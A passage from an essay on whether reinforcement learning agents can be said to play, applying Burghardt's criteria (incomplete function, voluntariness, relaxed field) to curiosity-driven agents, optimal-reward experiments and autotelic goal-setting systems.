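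Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest and most recent of these comparisons in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system, an agent that builds a model of its world and practises within that model. They judged each reward by how useful the resulting model was for tasks the agent met later. The rewards fell into three families: curiosity (prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress), entropy, and competency, which includes empowerment.

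Curiosity did best overall, though no single reward was best everywhere. On 25 tasks where agents controlled simulated bodies and received joint positions directly, many did as well as an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter that the agents saw as images, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. Competency rewards did poorly with images. Keller and colleagues suspect the cause is the difficulty of estimating mutual information from so many pixels, which would be a problem with the estimates rather than with the idea of empowerment.

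Simple rewards often did about as well as more complex ones, or better. Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's own features improved later performance by 17.7% on average, compared with 12.8% for Pathak's more elaborate version. Raw prediction error fails as a reward when an agent encounters a noisy screen, so it may have succeeded here partly because these simulated worlds contain little pure noise.

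The best results in Craftax came from Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current state with others from the same episode, and the other uses random network distillation to estimate how new the state is over the agent's whole lifetime. After 500,000 steps of training on the game's own reward, an agent that had first explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Keller and colleagues add that a reward with two timescales of novelty has also reproduced the exploratory behaviour and whole-brain activity of zebrafish.

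## Incomplete function, and the case for calling it reward maximization

A bumblebee that rolls a ball because it expects sugar is not playing, by Burghardt's first criterion. The agents that jumped back and forth over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge seem to be in the same position, since each jump probably earned them a novelty bonus. A sceptic can add that training shapes everything such an agent does, and that training works by raising reward. Whether this rules out play depends on what "function" means for a machine.

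### Function for what?

For animals, Burghardt measures function by "current survival". For a machine, at least four measures are possible: the reward the agent is collecting now, the reward it will get in a later task, its builders' purpose, and literal survival.

If function is judged by current reward, and that reward includes the intrinsic bonus, a curiosity-driven agent fails the criterion almost automatically. Sony's robot dog bit its toy when biting had the highest estimated learning progress, so the bite served its current reward. The same goes for an agent stuck in front of a noisy television. Only an agent's random actions and outdated habits, such as pushing a ball towards a goal that is no longer there, would count as play. This standard is not much use, because agents would meet it only when their training had failed.

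Exploration can also have later benefits. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) observe that what people learn while doing things for their own sake helps them solve practical problems afterwards. They wanted artificial agents to build up reusable skills in the same way. The Craftax agent that scored better after a period of free exploration fits this description. But Burghardt's standard concerns *current* survival, so delayed gains should not disqualify a machine, just as they do not disqualify young wasps that play-fight.

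Exploration that brings immediate gains, however, is no more playful than foraging. When designers add a novelty bonus to the game score, for example, finding a new room may lead straight to a key and more points. The agents that jumped over skulls had already collected every reward they could reliably get, and the jumping added nothing to the score and risked ending the game.

Judging function by the designer's purpose gives odd results. A human usually writes the reward function explicitly, as Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem*, and has some reason for writing it. Oudeyer's team wanted a robot that would organize its own learning, so the robot dog's biting served their purpose, whereas nobody wanted the dancing with skulls. By this standard, of the two, only the dancing could be play. Yet a dog can play with a stick even if the person throwing it wants to tire the dog out. Burghardt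 and two colleagues published their 1996 study of a softshell turtle's play as a study of environmental enrichment, which means giving captive animals something to do. That was the keepers' purpose in providing toys, not the turtle's. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, similarly separates an agent's goals from its designer's and treats the choice of goals for the agent as a problem in its own right.

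If survival is taken literally, the incomplete function criterion is too easy to meet, because most agents do not eat, tire or die. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Winning does nothing for its survival, so its moves would meet the criterion even though they are not play in the sense that a kitten's behavior is.

The table shows whether each behaviour would meet the criterion, that is, whether it would be less than fully functional.

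| Standard of function | Dancing with skulls | Robot dog biting a toy | AlphaZero winning at Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward, bonus included | Probably not | No | No |
| Later task reward | Probably | Yes, since it had no later task | No |
| Designer's purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most workable substitute for survival is a measure of success separate from the intrinsic reward, taken over the period in which the behaviour occurs. It could be a game score, food in a simulated world or the charge in a robot's battery. An agent with no such measure meets the criterion only because its behaviour has nothing to contribute to, so meeting it should count for little.

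### The argument that it is only reward maximization

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects the behaviour because it raises reward.
2. Whatever raises an agent's reward is functional for that agent.
3. Play is not fully functional.
4. Therefore the behaviour is not play.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the general outlook behind this argument in *Reward is enough*. They propose that everything we call intelligence, from perception to language, serves the single end of maximizing reward. Their example is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To get that one simple reward, it needs perception to recognize good nuts, movement to handle them, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are.

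"Reward Is Enough" argues that the choice of reward may not matter much, provided the world is rich enough. An agent that received a point for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. Play is not among the abilities the paper discusses, but the argument could easily be extended to it. On that view, young squirrels that chase each other up trees would be building skills that later keep them fed.

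The essayist Gwern applies similar reasoning to play and curiosity. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* (2023), he argues that a kitten has to practise pouncing because its genes cannot hold everything an adult cat has learned, and nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it. The makers of a robot cat, however, could copy the trained weights into every new body, and the robot would need only seconds or minutes to adjust.

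Gwern also argues that curious-looking behaviour may arise without curiosity. An agent trained across many varied simulations could learn to explore optimally for its task. It might seem curious to a naive observer, even though it "places zero intrinsic value on information".

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has T pulls left and a choice of two levers. One always pays 0.5. The other either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If it sticks to the known lever, it collects 0.5T. If it tries the unknown lever once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect

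0.5 + 0.75(T − 1)

The information is worth the difference, 0.25(T − 1). With ten pulls left it is worth 2.25, and the agent will try the unknown lever, but with one pull left it is worth nothing. If the agent knew that the second lever could never yield more than 0.4, the information would be worthless regardless of how many pulls remained. The agent would then not try that lever, but an agent with a novelty bonus of 1 for a first pull would.

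Effective exploration can also look like the opposite of curiosity. Gwern notes that a large group of robots that pool their experience may explore best if each one sticks to a single hypothesis.

This is a good reason not to infer play from fiddling. An optimal explorer that tries every lever is working for its task reward, so it fails the first criterion. But this reasoning does not apply to agents with a novelty bonus or a reward for learning progress, because their designers valued information for its own sake. A robot cat that kept pouncing on string after its hunting skills were complete would meet the criterion more easily than a kitten, whose pouncing may be practice.

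### Testing the premises

The premise about training is largely true, but agents take some actions at random, and some behaviour merely accompanies whatever earns the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

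The premise also establishes less than it seems to, because a suitably chosen reward signal can in principle encode any behaviour, as Silver and colleagues grant. If a rule gave a bumblebee one point for every ball it rolled, the bees in the London experiment would count as reward maximizers, but a biologist would learn nothing from this. Silver and colleagues' stronger claim is that abilities arise in the service of many rewards that nobody chose in order to produce them.

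A behaviour's history in training does not establish what the behaviour does now. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, Alexander points out that engineers often publish a trained model by itself, with no means of receiving a reward.

The most problematic premise is that whatever raises reward is functional. Burghardt's second criterion lists "rewarding" and "reinforcing" among the properties that help a behaviour qualify as play. If everything rewarding were also fully functional, any behaviour that met the second criterion by being rewarding would fail the first. The rough-and-tumble of young rats would then be excluded because of the evidence that it is rewarding.

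Sugar disqualifies the bee simply because it is food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues that shares its main title with the 2004 one, follows psychologists in distinguishing rewards from reward signals. Rewards are objects or events that an animal comes back for, while reward signals arise in its brain. Engineers use "reward" to mean only the signal. Sugar keeps a bee alive, whereas a novelty bonus is a number that changes the agent's weights, which the agent cannot eat or store. A bee that rolls a ball without getting sugar presumably has some reward signal too, or it would not keep coming back. The agent jumping over skulls is more like this bee than the one that gets sugar.

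Burghardt's criterion excludes only behaviour that is fully functional at the time it occurs, so the premise that play is not fully functional is true only in that restricted sense. Much play may still be useful in the long run. Burghardt divides play into three levels. Primary-process play has causes such as boredom or surplus energy and may have no lasting effect. Secondary-process play helps keep an animal fit and maintain its skills. Tertiary-process play may be crucial to development. He adds that play as a whole has no single function and, in some cases, perhaps none.

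The argument fails because it uses "functional" in two senses, and neither sense makes both premises true. If the word means "raises reward", the premise about reward is true, but animal play is functional too. If it means "contributes to current survival", play is less than fully functional, but a novelty bonus does not make behavior functional in that sense.

### The same argument applied to kittens

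The argument that a machine isn't playing because it is maximizing reward would also rule out play in kittens. Natural selection favoured kittens that pounced on things, presumably because this raised their reproductive success, and pouncing is also rewarding to the kitten.

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, think evolution probably made exploration and play pleasant because they contributed to reproductive success. The evidence goes against psychologists' earlier suspicion that animals explore only because exploring has led to food in the past. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats preferred unfamiliar places to food, and others in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. The drive to explore seems to be innate,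 and natural selection is the obvious explanation.

A sceptic could consistently accept the result and say that kittens only practise, but the objection would no longer be specific to machines.

The comparison with kittens requires only a reward system that drives play and a process of selection that shaped that system, and animals have both. It doesn't require animals to be reinforcement learning agents in the literal sense, so Alexander's doubts about whether humans are such agents don't undermine it. In his paper, for example, it is unclear whether a person who touches a hot stove receives the "punishment" at once or only after the brain has processed the signal.

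The deeper mistake is to assume that only one of two kinds of explanation can be true. A proximate explanation of a behaviour describes the mechanism in the individual. A kitten chases a string because the string moves and the kitten finds chasing moving things rewarding. An ultimate explanation gives the reason the species has this mechanism, perhaps that kittens that chased things grew up to be better hunters. Both can be true, and neither makes the chase less playful. Likewise, an agent can be playing even if training made its action more probable because the action earned a bonus.

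The one real difference between the cases is that an animal's reward is separate from its reproductive success, so a kitten can enjoy something that does it no good. A machine trained only on a novelty bonus has no second standard. The sceptic can therefore say that the bonus is the machine's only function, so whatever earns it must be fully functional. Researchers have, however, built some machines that have both a reward and a separate standard.

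### The optimal-reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward function evolution, or a designer, should give to an agent that will learn during its lifetime. They keep the reward function r, which drives learning, separate from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life from outside. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg maxᵣ 𝔼[F(h)], where w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩

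The formula describes a procedure if we read it from the right. We draw a world w from the range of worlds P that agents like this might face. We place the agent A in it with reward function r and let it learn from r for a lifetime, which produces a history h of everything it observed and did. We then score h with F and average the scores over many worlds. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest average.

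The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of meals, for instance, the agent gets a reward for each meal. The search for r* includes this candidate, so r* can never have a lower expected fitness, and it often does better because agents are limited. A reward for meals alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world and a learning method sure to find the best policy. Agents with short lives or poor models of their world do better if they also get rewards for things that tend to lead to meals. The paper describes evolved rewards as converting distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on behaviour, which is a computational version of the relation between ultimate and proximate explanations.

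Gwern's argument about the robot cat is compatible with this. He expects machines to do without play because they lack certain biological limitations, and the framework implies that rewards for play become useful when an agent is limited.

### Opening empty boxes

The team's main experiment, described most fully by Singh and colleagues, shows a reward for "play" arising in this way. The world is a six-by-six grid divided by barriers with gaps in them. Two of the four corners hold a box each, which makes six possible worlds. The agent can move in four directions, open a box and eat.

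A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes. The agent must therefore eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step, so it stays open for about ten steps on average. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry at all other times. Each meal adds one to its fitness.

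In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did during those steps could immediately raise its fitness.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes. These are the best ones for the version in which food arrived late:

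| State | Best reward function | Best function based on fitness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The rewards for hungry states are all negative, but only the differences between them matter here. In the middle column, a hungry agent loses 0.05 on an ordinary step and only 0.01 on a step when a box is half-open. Since a box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, this is in effect a reward of 0.04 for opening boxes. In the version with food throughout, the best reward for this state was positive, at 0.1 or 0.2. In the right-hand column, every hungry state has the same negative reward, so until food arrives the agent has no reason to prefer opening a box to standing in a corner.

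The agent with the best reward function learned where the boxes were and how to get to them during the foodless half of its life, and it ran back and forth opening them. When food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate from the start. The agent whose reward depended on fitness alone still had to discover that opening boxes led to food. Even after discovering this, it mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close.

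Opening the empty boxes was not functional at all for 10,000 steps if judged by current fitness, but it was functional throughout if judged by current reward. It was also useful over the agent's whole life, as an animal's practice may be. These three assessments do not conflict, and the first corresponds to Burghardt's wording. After step 10,000, the agent opened boxes with the same movements and for the same reward, but it now got food, so the behaviour no longer met his criterion. Since the reward function never changed, reward cannot be what determines whether a behaviour is fully functional.

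The experiment is a limited model of play. The researchers included the state of the boxes in their reward functions so that a reward for "playing with" boxes could emerge, and they chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would work better than waiting at one. The search showed that such a reward was useful, but the researchers supplied the idea. The agent was also hungry for the entire foodless period, which fits poorly with another of Burghardt's criteria, the relaxed state.

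Two companion experiments help show where the boundary lies. In one, worms appeared at random at the ends of three corridors, and the agent could see a worm only when they were in the same place. The best reward function gave some weight to eating and much more to doing things the agent had not done recently. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average, compared with 61 for agents that moved at random and about 1 for agents rewarded only for eating. The last group got stuck because their model of the world kept predicting worms where they had found them before.

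A reward for novelty drove the successful agents, but their exploration was a search for food that constantly brought in meals, so it fails Burghardt's first criterion, incomplete function. An intrinsic reward therefore does not guarantee that behavior meets this criterion.

In the other experiment, reported in the 2009 paper, eating raised fitness and drinking did not, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward functions penalized thirst, so drinking was rewarded even though it did not directly add to fitness. Yet nobody would call it play. Barto and colleagues conclude that no sharp line divides intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, which differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. Incomplete function is also a matter of degree, and the boxes experiment is a clear case because of the long wait before any food arrived.

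### Does the agent pursue the reward?

The term "reward maximization" also suggests that the agent acts in order to get reward. Turner argues that this does not follow from how the agent learned. In his account, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to occur again. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made the robot recognize rubbish and pick it up, but it need not give the robot any interest in the button.

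He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. He argues that training agents for high reward does not show that they aim at reward, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and says he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. According to a forum question titled *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disputed Turner's argument, replying that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

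Whether a curiosity-driven agent pursues reward probably depends on its design. In random network distillation, the policy receives the game screen and produces an action. The program calculates the bonus separately and uses it to adjust the weights. Such an agent may simply have acquired a habit of jumping over skulls. By contrast, Oudeyer's robots and the "self-aware" agent that Haber's team built estimate what each possible action would earn before they choose one, so it is reasonable to describe them as pursuing their intrinsic reward. But this does not rule out play, since a kitten at play may well be pursuing the pleasure of the chase.

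### Observations that could separate the two descriptions

If "reward maximization" means only that reward shaped the behaviour, no experiment could separate it from play, because the two descriptions are compatible. Experiments could test two narrower claims, that the apparent play is really work for the task reward and that the agent acts for the sake of its bonus.

Experimenters could test whether the behaviour is work by removing the task reward, keeping the bonus and letting learning continue. Animal research offers a precedent. A sound that a rat associates with food gradually stops being rewarding unless food sometimes follows it. The chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food, which is part of the evidence that exploration is not just a means to food. If agents in Montezuma's Revenge stopped jumping over skulls once the game no longer gave points, the jumping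 was probably a by-product of scoring. If they continued, the score was not sustaining it.

If the engineers remove the bonus instead, the result depends on whether the agent is still learning. If they have frozen the weights, its behaviour will not change. If learning continues, each jump will earn less than the algorithm predicted, and jumping will become less probable. This decline would show that the bonus had been maintaining the behaviour, but it would not rule out play, since an animal would presumably also stop playing in time if play ceased to be rewarding.

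Devaluation is a better test of whether the agent acts for the sake of the bonus. Psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill of that food, and then see whether it still presses when no food arrives. A rat that presses less was pressing to get the food, while one that presses as before was acting out of habit. Experimenters could run a comparable test on an agent by separately training the predictor network on thousands of images of the skull, until the bonus for seeing it was close to zero. They would then watch the agent before its policy learned anything more. A random network distillation agent should go on jumping, because nothing its policy receives has changed. Haber's agent should lose interest at once, if its self-model had been updated. Turner's definition suggests a further test, in which the agent chooses between the activity without the bonus and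 the bonus without the activity.

None of these tests would identify Gwern's optimal explorer, because it has no bonus to remove. To detect it, the experimenters could offer useless information, for example by adding a third box to the grid that opens like the others but never contains food. An optimal explorer would open it a few times, if at all, and then ignore it. If an agent keeps returning to the third box long after it has had ample chance to learn that the box is always empty, the prospect of a later meal cannot explain why.

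## Voluntary behaviour, done for its own sake in a relaxed state

An agent that keeps opening a box it has learned is always empty gains nothing by it, so the behaviour meets Burghardt's first criterion. The second criterion, that play is voluntary or rewarding, concerns why the agent opens the box. The fifth, that play begins in a relaxed field, concerns when the agent opens it and whether it would stop if something more pressing came up.

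### Seven words joined by "or"

A behaviour meets the second criterion if it is any one of spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic. This is sensible for animals such as turtles, but it makes the criterion far too easy for machines to meet. Reward shapes everything a reinforcement learning agent learns to do, so all of its learned behaviour is "reinforcing". A robot arm that has learned to pack biscuits therefore meets the criterion as easily as a robot left alone with toys.

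Biologists often use a stricter test, which is whether an animal will learn a different behaviour for the chance to play. *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation* (Bateson, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats learned to take the correct turn in a maze when the reward was a chance to play, which shows that they wanted to play. But the biscuit packer could pass this test too, because if pressing a switch starts the conveyor belt and packing earns reward, the arm will learn to press the switch.

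"Pleasurable" is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether anything feels pleasant to an agent, even when an engineer can read its reward function and every weight in its network. "Spontaneous" and "intentional" are easier to check but exclude very little. An untrained network that moves a robot's arm at random behaves spontaneously, and a chess program that searches for a winning move acts intentionally in at least a minimal sense.

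Bateson's list of features overlaps with Burghardt's but requires several of these properties together. Play must be spontaneous and rewarding, and the player must be intrinsically motivated, needing no external reward. This excludes the biscuit packer, whose reward depends on the biscuits. Bateson's list comes close to a useful standard for machines, but it does not require the agent to have had anything else to do.

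### What a choice would require

A better reading of "voluntary" would require the agent to have alternatives, including doing nothing, and would exclude any activity determined by an outside instruction or task score. The choice could still have causes, as a kitten's decision to chase a string does.

Research on people supports the emphasis on choice. Children often mention autonomy when asked what makes an activity playful, according to *Not Playing by the Rules*. In that study, children who were given very easy goals put in more effort than they needed to reach them. Difficulty alone probably wasn't the attraction, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. The researchers suggest that the children may have enjoyed choosing the extra effort for themselves. Because the experimenters set the goals, play seems possible even when someone else sets the goal, as long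 as the player can choose how to reach it.

*How Playfulness Motivates* reports interviews with people about building things playfully and non-playfully. Fourteen participants said they immediately took the playful task to mean they were free to build what they wanted. Sixteen described constraints or a loss of meaning in the non-playful task, and one felt as if a voice were telling her "do this, do this".

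Having alternatives is not quite enough to make behaviour voluntary, as a study of dogs shows. Mazzini, Senn and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive-like behavioural traits in pet dogs with extreme motivation for toy play*, tested 105 dogs that were keen on toys. They shut each dog's favourite toy in a box for three minutes while a food puzzle lay within reach. In another test, the toy sat on a shelf while the owner invited the dog to play without it. The researchers scored each dog's fixation on the toy, and 33 dogs scored above the midpoint of the range. These dogs spent longer trying to get into the box and often ignored the food or their owner. The proportion can't be generalised to all dogs, because the team had advertised for dogs with an excessive love of toys.

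Toy play is clearly rewarding for these dogs, and they had alternatives. Yet Mazzini and colleagues compare the dogs' behaviour to addiction, in which an activity can become compulsive and may even stop being rewarding. A test of whether behaviour is voluntary should therefore vary the alternatives and check whether the choice ever changes. An agent that stays in front of a noisy television whatever else is in the room would be a poor example of voluntary behaviour.

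On this reading, the Sony robot dog in the Playground Experiment fits the criterion well. It switched between activities as its learning progress changed, and no task score favoured any of them. AlphaZero fits poorly because it has to make a move and the result of the game determines which moves it learns to make. Language models are harder to classify. In *Is this Machine Playing?*, researchers gave one a curious disposition and replied "continue" whenever it stopped. These prompts kept the model acting but did not specify its activities.

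### Agents that set their own goals

Machine-learning researchers have made "autotelic", the last word in Burghardt's list, a technical term. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses it for agents that generate, pursue and master their own goals. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

Burghardt uses "autotelic" to describe an activity done for its own sake, while Colas and colleagues use it to describe an agent that sets its own goals. An agent with only a novelty bonus is not autotelic in the second sense, because nothing in it represents a goal, even though its exploring may serve no further purpose. An agent that chose its own goals from a list of warehouse jobs its owner wants done would be autotelic in the second sense, but it would not be doing those jobs for their own sake.

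In this framework, a goal g is a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a block should end up. R is a reward function that measures success. It might be defined as

R(s) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − z‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise

where φ(s) is the block's position in state s and ε is how near counts as near enough. The policy receives z along with the state, so the same network can act differently when it has a different goal.

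The agent observes its situation, selects a goal, tries to reach it and stores what happened. It then calculates its own rewards from the stored experience and updates its policy. It can also learn from failures. If a block ends up in the wrong place, the agent can relabel the attempt as a successful attempt to put it there.

Goals can come from several sources. In the simplest systems, engineers define a range of positions, and any of them can be a goal. Other systems draw on states the agent has already visited, or train a network to produce images like those the agent has seen, which limits the agent to goals resembling its past experience. IMAGINE avoids this limit by expressing goals in language. It finds templates in the sentences it has learned and recombines them, so it can attempt things it has never seen.

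The agent also needs a way to choose among its goals. Choosing at random would waste time on trivial or impossible goals. Some systems select goals of intermediate difficulty, which leads to a version of the noisy-TV problem. If a goal depends on the toss of a coin, the agent will succeed half the time however much it practises, so the goal will always look moderately difficult.

Learning progress helps here as well, though now it measures improvement in reaching a goal rather than in making predictions. One system in the survey gives each goal the value

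v = (1 − SR) × LP

where SR is the agent's recent success rate and LP is the size of the recent change in that rate. The following figures are invented to show how it works.

| Goal | Success rate a while ago | Recent success rate | LP | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a mark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide a block into a slot | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
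| Stack five blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chose goals in proportion to v would try to stack two blocks three times as often as it tried to slide one into the slot. It would ignore the goal it has mastered and the one that is still too hard for it. Because LP counts a fall in success as well as a rise, the agent would also return to skills it is losing. If its success at pushing dropped from 0.95 to 0.70, the value of that goal would rise from 0 to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

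### Whose goals are they?

Engineers write the rule that selects these goals, and they usually also define what counts as achieving them. Colas and colleagues sort agents into three grades of autonomy. In the lowest, which includes XLand's agents, engineers define both how goals are represented and the reward functions that determine whether they are achieved. Agents in the middle grade learn their own representations of goals, and those in the highest also learn their own reward functions. Only a handful of systems reach the highest grade.

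In one of these, the agent receives a number that stands for a skill, and a second network predicts the number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets more reward when the number is easier to predict. Over time it develops a distinct behaviour for each number, without an engineer choosing those behaviours in advance.

Whether the part that generates a goal lies inside the agent is a poor test of whether the goal is the agent's own, because where the agent ends is partly a matter of description. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, is an example. At the start of each episode, a mechanism selects how heavily to weight intrinsic reward relative to the game score. Its designers described this as a way of adjusting the reward. Colas and colleagues point out that if we treat the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic. This change of description alters neither the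 program's code nor its behaviour, so it cannot determine whether Agent57 plays.

The fact that somebody else wrote the goal generator cannot matter much either. If an individual's goals were its own only when it had designed the process that produced them, no animal would have its own goals. Kittens, for example, did not choose to find moving string attractive.

A more useful question is whether the agent's goals depend on its experience. Experimenters could copy one goal generator into two robots, give them different toys for a week and then put each in the same room. If the robots consistently set themselves different goals, those goals reflect what each has learned. A generator that picked at random from a fixed list would produce the same spread of goals in both.

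Agents given the same freedom may also tend to make different choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people with language models that choose their own goals in a controlled environment. Different models showed distinct patterns of behaviour, though none matched the full range of human exploration. These patterns suggest that the choices depend partly on the model, not only on the task. This is weak evidence that the choices are the model's own, since the patterns could simply be a result of training.

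An engineer's authorship therefore does not stop a goal from being the agent's own in the sense the second criterion requires. The problem with the warehouse agent is instead that its owner limited the list to jobs that needed doing, so its choice is closer to a worker's choice of which order to fill first.

### The argument that machines cannot "just play"

*"Play" in Biological Life and Artificial Intelligence*, an MA dissertation, argues that current machines cannot "just play", for two reasons. The first reason is that playing is different from playing games. Children's play is free, disorderly and done for its own sake, while games add fixed rules, winning and losing. In animals and people, play comes first and games develop from it, but engineers start machines on games. The second reason is that play depends on a living being's body, emotions and surroundings.

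The dissertation applies this to two kinds of learning program. One learns the video game Snake from rewards and punishments, and its only motivation is to maximize reward. The other got through 11 levels of a Mario game driven only by curiosity. The author argues that because researchers programmed the curiosity and built the game, the program didn't invent the play or the world it played in.

The distinction between play and games is sound, and some engineers accept it. In *Understanding Human Creativity for Computational Play*, Zook, Riedl and Magerko complain that game-playing programs, which mostly follow known rules in order to win, have no concept of what it means to play. They argue that an agent able to play with people would also need to work out unclear rules, invent new ones and change existing ones, as children do. They treat these abilities, though, as requirements for engineers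 to meet. The abilities also describe an unusually rich kind of play, since a turtle can bat a basketball around without inventing any rules.

The complaint about programmed curiosity is weaker because it would also count against animals. The dissertation itself quotes the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's conclusion that animals' urge to play is innate. It also concedes that people are born into an already structured world.

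The dissertation argues that a machine would need to be capable of irrationality to play genuinely. This is hard to assess, because adding random actions to a program is easy and does not make it playful. The dissertation also reports the view of the psychologists Peter Gray and Lev Vygotsky that even children's free play has rules, though often unspoken ones. For example, two boys wrestling for fun both know that they must not hurt each other.

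Panksepp found that rats still played after he had removed the upper part of their brains, which suggests that play depends on older regions. He also distinguished the brain system for play from the one for seeking, which drives exploration. Drugs such as amphetamines, which raise dopamine, make animals explore vigorously but play much less. This suggests that making a machine curious would not necessarily make it playful.

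The separation is incomplete, because blocking dopamine receptors also reduces play. Panksepp's evidence also comes from mammals, and requiring a mammalian brain system for play would be inconsistent with the dissertation's acceptance that octopuses play. But the warning about curiosity is sound. A robot rewarded only for learning progress will abandon a ball once it can predict everything the ball does, whereas the turtle at the National Zoo kept returning to its basketball for years. An agent that sets itself new things to do with a familiar ball behaves more like the turtle.

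The dissertation limits its conclusion to current systems and raises the possibility that the strict rationality of machines is a kind of irrationality. It makes a reasonable case that curiosity is not enough for play, but it does not show that a machine could never do something for its own sake.

### Can a machine without needs be relaxed?

Most animals play when nothing more urgent needs doing. Bateson writes that play is usually the first activity to disappear when an animal is stressed, anxious, hungry or ill. Wild meerkats played more when researchers gave them extra food. In West Bengal, undernourished boys aged 7 to 18 months played less vigorously than well-nourished ones.

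Burghardt's fifth criterion is that an animal plays in a relaxed field, meaning that it is free from stress. This is informative because the animal could have been hungry, ill or afraid, and would probably have stopped playing if it had been. Most artificial agents have no hunger, illness or fear. Taken literally, the criterion is easy for them to meet, as it would be for a stone, because they cannot be stressed.

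If an agent has no needs and no competing task, it is more accurate to say that the criterion does not apply than that the agent meets it, because nothing could have made the agent fail. Since all five criteria must hold for behaviour to count as play, whether such an agent plays should remain an open question.

Food and good care were reasonable evidence that the bumblebees were relaxed, because bees can go hungry and would then need to forage. Good conditions can count as similar evidence for a machine only if it has something that could compete with its play, as foraging could for the bees.

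### Raising the stakes

The nearest counterpart is an agent that adds its extrinsic reward e to its intrinsic reward i, with a weight β on the intrinsic part:

r = e + βi

Colas and colleagues describe this kind of balance as a goal an agent can set for itself. The original Never Give Up agent trains with different values of β, and Agent57 learns which value to select.

Suppose a robot can either handle a ball, which brings an intrinsic reward of 0.3 per step, or do a job, which brings an extrinsic reward. With β = 0.5, the ball is worth 0.15 per step, so the robot does better to work only if the job brings more than that. This ignores later rewards, which a real agent would also take into account. A relaxed field for this robot would be a period when it has no significant extrinsic reward to gain or lose.

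One test is to increase the reward for the robot's task and measure whether it spends less time with the ball. If it does, its exploration gives way to more important activities, as play does in most animals. This would not be very surprising, though, because an agent that maximizes the sum of curiosity and task rewards will switch to the task whenever the task reward becomes large enough.

Stress can also suppress play in animals. Bateson reports that rats stopped playing as soon as they were exposed to cat hair, and that their play remained suppressed for several days. The rats are unlikely to have stopped because they had something more useful to do, since there was no cat to run away from. A good test should therefore separate the robot's needs from its opportunities.

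The experimenters could give the robot a battery, a charger and a ball that has no effect on the battery. Running out of charge would end the run and bring a large extrinsic penalty. The policy would need to receive the charge level and the state of the charger, and training would have to cover every combination of them. Otherwise the robot could not be expected to respond. The experimenters would then measure how much time it spent with the ball in three conditions:

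| Condition | A robot that only adds its rewards | An animal whose play needs a relaxed field |
|---|---|---|
| Battery full | Handles the ball | Plays |
| Battery low, charger working | Goes to the charger | Looks for food |
| Battery low, charger locked for a while | Goes back to the ball | Plays little or not at all |

The last row separates the two. While the charger is locked, the robot cannot recharge its battery, so the ball is again the best source of reward if handling it uses no charge. The hungry agent that kept opening empty boxes in Singh and colleagues' experiment was in a similar position.

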